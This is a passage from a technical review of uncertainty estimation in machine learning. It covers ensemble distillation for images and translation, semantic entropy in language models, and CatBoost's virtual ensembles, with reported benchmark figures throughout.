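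On ImageNet, a single network reached 75.9% accuracy, an ensemble of ten reached 79.0%, and the student reached 77.1%. A student trained to match only the ensemble's average prediction reached 77.0%, so learning the spread of predictions did not reduce accuracy. The student was worse than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, the AUROC of reverse mutual information fell from 62.7 for the ensemble to 53.2 for the student, little better than the 50 expected from guessing.

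This drop occurred because the student did not learn to predict the ensemble's disagreement for objects it had never seen. A Dirichlet distribution can represent that disagreement well enough, because Ryabinin and colleagues got 62.9 when they scored the proxy targets computed directly from the ensemble's predictions on the test images. On three other datasets, of corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and naturally misleading images, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was slightly better at detection than the one trained on the distribution when both used total uncertainty. Training on the distribution thus brought no clear benefit on images at this scale.

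### Uncertainty about whole sentences

Translation raises a further problem because the output is a sequence. A translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Computing the entropy of the whole prediction exactly requires a sum over every possible sentence, and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁹² sequences of 20 tokens.

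Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out how to estimate uncertainty from the few candidate sentences that a model's search already produces. One estimate uses the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Another averages the entropy over all possible tokens at each position. They divide both by the sentence's length, because otherwise length alone would make a sentence seem more uncertain.

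This paper introduced reverse mutual information, which is more practical to estimate because it needs only sentences sampled from the combined ensemble, whereas an exact estimate of ordinary mutual information needs sentences sampled from each member separately. For each sentence, the estimate compares the ensemble's log-probability with the average of the members' log-probabilities, which the search has already computed. It approaches the true value as the number of sampled sentences grows, unlike the estimate of ordinary mutual information that requires equally little computation.

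Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten English-to-German translation models. Total uncertainty was the best measure for identifying poor translations. When computed from the chosen tokens, it had a prediction-rejection ratio of 45.8, compared with 28.9 for reverse mutual information. They caution that this test scores a translation by its overlap with a reference, so a good translation in different words counts as poor.

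The opposite held for out-of-distribution inputs. Given French sentences, the models often copied the words into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for English, and its AUROC was at most 27. Mutual information scored 65 and reverse mutual information 80. The members were all confident, but their probabilities differed enough to reveal that the input was unfamiliar. In speech recognition, the choice of measure made little difference. Malinin and Gales think this is probably because speech models are usually very confident and become less so on unfamiliar recordings, so total uncertainty rises as well.

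Ryabinin and colleagues applied their distillation method to the same translation task. The ensemble raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 28.8 to 30.1, and the student reached 29.5. It also kept part of the ensemble's ability to detect unusual inputs (AUROC):

| Input | Ensemble, total | Ensemble, reverse mutual information | Student, total | Student, reverse mutual information |
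|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in shuffled order | 83.7 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 97.1 |
| Transcribed speech | 67.8 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| German | 39.5 | 82.4 | 38.3 | 70.9 |
| French | 25.0 | 73.6 | 15.9 | 60.1 |

This is better evidence for distribution distillation than the ImageNet results. A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction provides only total uncertainty, which is worse than chance at detecting German and French inputs. The distilled disagreement detects both, though it scores 12 to 14 points lower than the ensemble's own.

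### Later work by Fathullah and Gales

In *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022), Gales and Yassir Fathullah, also at Cambridge, removed the need for a separate ensemble. During training, their network adds random noise before its final layer several times, which produces a set of slightly different predictions. The same network learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches them, and at test time it runs once without the noise. They could not compare it with the 2020 method, which became unstable because their networks were so confident on the CIFAR-100 training images.

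The new method raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.7%, while an ensemble of five networks reached 79.3%. In detecting SVHN images, the network's total uncertainty had an AUROC of 86.0, compared with 81.8 for an ordinary network. Its data uncertainty scored 87.7 and its knowledge uncertainty 81.2. Knowledge uncertainty would have scored highest if the method had separated it from data uncertainty as intended.

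*Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023) replaced the Dirichlet distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The student predicts the centre and spread of this distribution for each logit. The teacher was a set of snapshots from a single training run, which took 1.5 times as much compute as training one model, instead of five times. The student translated as well as an ensemble of five independently trained models and was better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On medical text, knowledge uncertainty gave an AUROC of 73.1 for the student, 61.9 for the ensemble and 57.1 for a student that used the proxy method.

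The student outperformed the ensemble, so it was doing something other than reproducing the ensemble's disagreement. To find out what, Fathullah and colleagues fitted Laplace distributions directly to the ensemble's logits and drew new predictions from them. This alone raised the ensemble's score on medical text to 72.1, but lowered its score on Reddit posts from 63.7 to 56.1. They also found that the ensemble, unlike the student, became more confident as sentences got longer, which hid unfamiliar texts with long sentences. Part of the student's advantage may therefore come from removing this length bias, not from a better estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

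### Semantic entropy in language models

Research on language models addressed uncertainty over sequences, but mostly without ensembles. Suppose a model answers a question with "1969", "In 1969" and "The year was 1969", each a third of the time. The entropy over sentences is 1.10, although all three answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn and colleagues proposed using a second language model to group sampled answers by meaning, then computing the entropy over the groups. This measure, which they call semantic entropy, is zero in the example. They acknowledge that it still gives too much weight to the probabilities of unimportant words.

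*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the data uncertainty term, computed under a single model, in the decomposition that Malinin and Gales used. The knowledge uncertainty term requires an average over many plausible models, which is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. A single language model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore has a semantic entropy of zero, much as the translation models were confident when they copied French. Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, including in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which proposes another uncertainty measure for language models.

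Research on ensemble distillation also continues outside language models. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reviews Hydra as an example of "one-to-one" distillation, in which each ensemble member has its own student.

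## Uncertainty in gradient boosting, and its use in CatBoost

Distillation reduces the computation needed to run an ensemble, but every member still has to be trained first. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin and colleagues avoided training each member separately for gradient boosting models by extracting a whole ensemble from one training run.

Gradient boosting predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, using tests such as whether a person is over 40, and gives every input in a leaf the same value. With squared error, boosting starts with a rough prediction, measures its error on each training row and fits a tree to those errors. It then multiplies the tree's output by the learning rate ε, adds the result to the prediction and repeats, often for hundreds of trees. Suppose the target is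 10, the first prediction is 0 and ε is 0.1. If each tree fits the remaining error exactly, the prediction rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. For other losses, each tree fits the negative gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the correction for each row.

Boosting works especially well on tables that mix numbers and categories, such as medical or financial records. In *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) still rank it among the most powerful and widely adopted methods for such data. In *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, Brophy and Lowd (2022) cite the head of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, who called boosted trees the most "glaring difference" between what competitors use and what academics favour. CatBoost, Yandex's open-source boosting library, is one of the three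 best-known implementations, along with XGBoost and LightGBM.

### Splitting the variance of a numerical prediction

A boosted classifier already returns probabilities, so the entropy decomposition works for an ensemble of classifiers without any change. A boosted regression model normally returns a single number, which carries no information about uncertainty. In 2020, Duan and colleagues published NGBoost, which returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution instead. Malinin and colleagues built a similar model in CatBoost. For a true value y, training minimises

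ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A larger σ reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but raises the first term on every row, so the model learns to predict a large σ only where the targets are noisy. A single model like this therefore estimates data uncertainty but not knowledge uncertainty.

With several models, the entropy of the average prediction has no simple formula, so Malinin and colleagues used the variance:

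total variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' variances.

The first term on the right measures knowledge uncertainty and the second measures data uncertainty. Suppose two members predict tomorrow's temperature. One gives a mean of 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and the other a mean of 14 with a variance of 3. Each mean is 2 degrees from their average, so the knowledge uncertainty is 4. The data uncertainty is the average of the two variances, which is 2, so the total is 6. If both had predicted 12 degrees with a variance of 6, the total would still be 6, but all of it would be data uncertainty.

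The variance does not capture the shape of the distribution, and it depends on the scale of the predictions. Multiplying every prediction by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred. Malinin and colleagues warn that this can cause problems when a model's predictions for unfamiliar inputs are on a very different scale from its usual ones.

### Three ways to build the ensemble

The simplest of the three ensembles consists of separately trained models. Each model uses a different random seed, and each tree is trained on a random half of the training rows. This makes the models differ, but does not guarantee that they differ by the right amount.

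Another ensemble uses stochastic gradient Langevin boosting, which Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova introduced in *SGLB* (2020). It adds Gaussian noise to each row's gradient before fitting a tree, and it shrinks the existing model slightly at every step:

new model = (1 − γε) × current model + ε × new tree.

The noise has a variance of 2N/(βε), where N is the number of training rows and β and γ are settings. After enough steps, the probability of ending up with a particular set of leaf values θ approaches

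p(θ) ∝ exp(−β × L(θ) − βγ × ‖Γθ‖²),

where L is the average loss on the training data and Γ is a matrix that depends on how the algorithm builds trees. Malinin and colleagues set β to N and γ to 1/(2N). Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the first term becomes the log-likelihood of the whole dataset, and the second becomes the logarithm of a normal distribution centred on zero. The product of a likelihood and a prior is proportional to the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data. In the limit, each trained model is therefore a random draw from the posterior.

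The noise matters most where data are scarce, because a leaf's value is an average over its rows. With a learning rate of 0.1, these settings give the noise on each row a standard deviation of about 4.5. Averaging reduces that to 0.1 in a leaf with 2,000 rows, but only to 2 in a leaf with five, so models trained with different seeds should disagree more in regions with little data.

Both of these ensembles require training ten models, while the virtual ensemble requires only one. Malinin and colleagues trained a single Langevin model with 1,000 trees and used shortened versions of it as the members. They took one at every 50th tree in the second half, which gave ten members with 550, 600 and so on up to 1,000 trees. They left out the first half because the guarantee holds only after many steps, and skipped the models in between because neighbouring ones are almost identical. Prediction also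 takes no more computation than with a single model, because the computer has to add up all 1,000 trees anyway and only needs to record the running total at ten points and correct each for the shrinkage that came later.

### Results on 18 datasets

Malinin and colleagues tested the ensembles on eight classification and ten regression datasets. Real out-of-distribution examples were hard to find, so they made them from other datasets, using rows from Year MSD, a table of measurements from songs, for most tests. They normalised the numerical columns with the mean and variance of the original training data and filled the categorical columns with random categories.

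The table gives the AUROC for detecting these rows with Langevin models:

| Dataset | Task | Full ensemble, total | Full ensemble, knowledge | Virtual ensemble, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | classification | 51 | 89 | 85 |
| Kick | classification | 58 | 98 | 89 |
| Amazon | classification | 86 | 74 | 67 |
| Protein | regression | 91 | 99 | 94 |
| Energy | regression | 89 | 100 | 32 |
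| Wine | regression | 56 | 72 | 49 |

In the full ensemble, knowledge uncertainty beat total uncertainty on 15 of the 18 datasets. Amazon was the clearest exception, although an ensemble trained on random subsamples did better there, scoring 88 with knowledge uncertainty. The two kinds of full ensemble performed about equally on most of the other datasets, so the theoretical advantage of Langevin boosting made little practical difference.

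Ensembles barely improved error detection. The prediction-rejection ratio on Adult was 72 for both one model and ten, and on Kick it fell from 45 to 44. Malinin and colleagues attribute this partly to a boosted model already being a sum of many trees, so averaging ten of them only produces a larger sum. They also note that knowledge uncertainty was much smaller than data uncertainty in their artificial examples, so adding it hardly changed the ranking by total uncertainty.

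The virtual ensemble's knowledge uncertainty detected the foreign rows better than a single Langevin model's total uncertainty on seven of the eight classification datasets, without extra computation. But it scored below 50, worse than guessing, on five of the ten regression datasets.

### Why the virtual ensemble falls short

Members of a virtual ensemble are strongly correlated because each one contains all the trees of the members before it. Their disagreement about an input measures how much the later trees changed its prediction. Those trees correct errors on the training data, so the changes may be largest for familiar inputs that are hard to fit. The results on the Energy dataset fit this explanation. The virtual ensemble's knowledge uncertainty was worse than guessing at finding foreign rows but better than the full ensemble's at finding errors, with a prediction-rejection ratio of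 54 against 31.

Malinin and colleagues attribute the gap between classification and regression to the categorical columns in their classification datasets rather than to the task itself. In preliminary experiments on artificial data, they had noticed that such columns affect how much the members of a virtual ensemble differ. They did not test this on the real datasets, for instance by removing the categorical columns.

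Random forests train their trees independently. When Malinin and colleagues divided a forest of 1,000 trees into ten groups, the groups detected foreign rows about as well as ten separate forests did (86 against 87 on Adult). Parts of one model can therefore work as an ensemble. The difficulty with boosting is that each tree depends on the ones before it.

The structure of decision trees also limits full ensembles. If a tree's highest split on age is at 70, it treats an age of 75 and an impossible age of 300 the same way. Predictions therefore stay constant beyond the edge of the data, so ensemble members that agree at the edge also agree far beyond it.

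Two artificial problems show when this matters. The first had two categorical columns with nine values each, and the training data left out a heart-shaped group of the 81 combinations. An ensemble of ten Langevin models and a virtual ensemble both identified the missing combinations perfectly. The second was a spiral of three classes with continuous coordinates. The full ensemble could tell empty regions from class boundaries, but some knowledge uncertainty also appeared along the boundaries, probably because each model placed its splits slightly differently. The virtual ensemble had difficulty telling empty regions from boundaries.

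### What CatBoost offers

CatBoost offered Langevin boosting as a training option before it added uncertainty features. A later release, described in the note *Uncertainty prediction*, added the posterior_sampling setting, which turns on Langevin boosting and fixes the noise and shrinkage at the values from the paper. The next release extended the feature to classifiers and corrected an error that had made the library return a standard deviation where the formula needs a variance.

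The current documentation page, CatBoost's *Uncertainty*, defines data, knowledge and total uncertainty with the formulas from the paper. After training, a user calls CatBoost's *virtual_ensembles_predict*, which splits the model into ten shortened versions by default. What it returns depends on the model:

| Model | Output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | mean prediction, knowledge uncertainty |
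| Regression with the RMSEWithUncertainty loss | mean prediction, knowledge uncertainty, data uncertainty |
| Classification | data uncertainty, total uncertainty |

The RMSEWithUncertainty loss trains a model to predict a variance as well as a mean. For classifiers, the user must subtract data uncertainty from total uncertainty to get knowledge uncertainty. The built-in function provides the ensemble that needs the least compute of the three, but it was also the least reliable in the paper, particularly for regression. Users with enough compute can train several models with different seeds and apply the same formulas to their predictions.

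### Better samples from the posterior

Tan, Huertas and Zhao (2023) tried to improve the virtual ensemble in *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in Gradient Boosting via Cyclical Gradient MCMC*. They work on fraud and customer risk at Amazon, and they consider full ensembles almost impossible to deploy in production because of the resources they need. They argue that many different sets of trees can explain the same data, while a single Langevin run tends to stay near one of them. Their method multiplies the gradients by a factor that falls from 10 to 1 over 200 trees, then jumps back to 10. The large steps at the start of each cycle push the model towards a new solution, and the method saves one ensemble member at the end of the cycle.

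They tested it on the weather data from *Shifts*, which makes for a more realistic test than rows from an unrelated table. The models learned to predict rain and snow from records of tropical, dry and mild climates, and had to recognise records from snowy and polar ones. Tan and colleagues report these AUROC scores for knowledge uncertainty:

| Method | Trees | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual ensemble of ten | 2,000 | 67.3 |
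| Cyclical virtual ensemble of ten | 2,000 | 71.5 |
| Full ensemble of ten | 10,000 | 71.2 |
| Full ensemble of 30 | 30,000 | 73.3 |

The cyclical method matched ten full models with a fifth of the trees, but its accuracy in the unfamiliar climates fell from 52.5% to 50.7%. Even 30 full models scored far below the 89 and 98 that ensembles had reached on Adult and Kick, which suggests the artificial rows in the original paper were easier to detect.

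Two of the original authors, Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova, took a different approach with Beliakov in *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022). They showed that boosting with suitably randomised trees is equivalent to Gaussian process inference, a much older statistical method. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a formula called a kernel that determines how similar a function's values should be at any two inputs. In boosting, the kernel reflects how often random trees put the two inputs in the same leaf. They proved that a boosted model with squared error and shrinkage converges to the process's average prediction given the data, and they gave a rate of convergence, whereas no such rate is known for Langevin boosting.

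The average alone gives no uncertainty, so they also devised a way to draw samples:

1. Build a random function from trees with random splits and random leaf values.
2. Subtract it from the training targets, and add a little noise.
3. Train an ordinary boosted model on what remains.
4. Add the random function back to the trained model.

Near the training data, the boosted model learns to cancel the random function, so all samples give similar predictions. In regions without training data, nothing cancels the function, so the samples give different predictions.

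Ustimenko and colleagues repeated the 2020 tests on the ten regression datasets. Their method detected foreign rows better than the full Langevin ensemble on seven, including Wine (87 against 72) and Boston (88 against 80). It did worse on Kin8nm (41 against 45), where both were below chance. Its predictions were also more accurate on most datasets, with a typical error of 4.30 against 5.10 on Concrete, so better models may explain part of the improvement in detection. The method applies only to regression, and it loses the virtual ensemble's main advantage because every sample needs its own training run. CatBoost now includes it as the function *sample_gaussian_process*.

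### Alternatives from other researchers

Brophy and Lowd's method, IBUG, estimates uncertainty from similar training examples and works with any boosted regression model. For a new input, it counts how many trees put each training row in the same leaf as that input, then uses the spread of the true values in the rows with the highest counts as the variance. Brophy and Lowd compared IBUG with CatBoost's uncertainty method on 22 datasets, using a score that rewards predicted distributions for being narrow and close to the true value. IBUG was significantly better on nine datasets and worse on eight, with five ties. Averaging the two methods' outputs was better than CatBoost alone on 18 datasets and worse on two.

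They also found that CatBoost's variances were often too large or too small overall. Rescaling them on held-out data improved the score on 17 of the 22 datasets, more than for any other method in the comparison. IBUG predicts more slowly because it has to search the training rows. The comparison covers only total uncertainty, so it does not show whether either method can separate ignorance from noise.

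Fang and colleagues define uncertainty differently, as how much a prediction would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. Their algorithms average the trees instead of summing them, and either ignore a random selection of earlier trees at each step or grow several trees in parallel. They prove that the resulting predictions approach a normal distribution as the dataset grows, which lets them calculate confidence intervals for the underlying function and prediction intervals for new observations.

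Fang and colleagues criticise the virtual ensemble for having no formal guarantees, and the Gaussian process method for rerunning boosting for every sample. The first criticism is slightly too strong, since Malinin and colleagues have a guarantee in the limit, though it doesn't cover a model with 1,000 trees. The new method's guarantees require the structure of the trees to be independent of the target values, which is not normally the case in boosting, although Fang and colleagues report good results without enforcing this.

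Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, argue that a good out-of-distribution detection score does not show that any of these methods estimates knowledge uncertainty correctly. They took the columns of 13 real tables and generated artificial targets from known distributions, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty and compare it with the estimates. Of the 17 methods they tested, two based on Gaussian processes were the most accurate. Most methods captured the spread of plausible functions better than the model's systematic error, which an ensemble cannot reveal when all its members share it.
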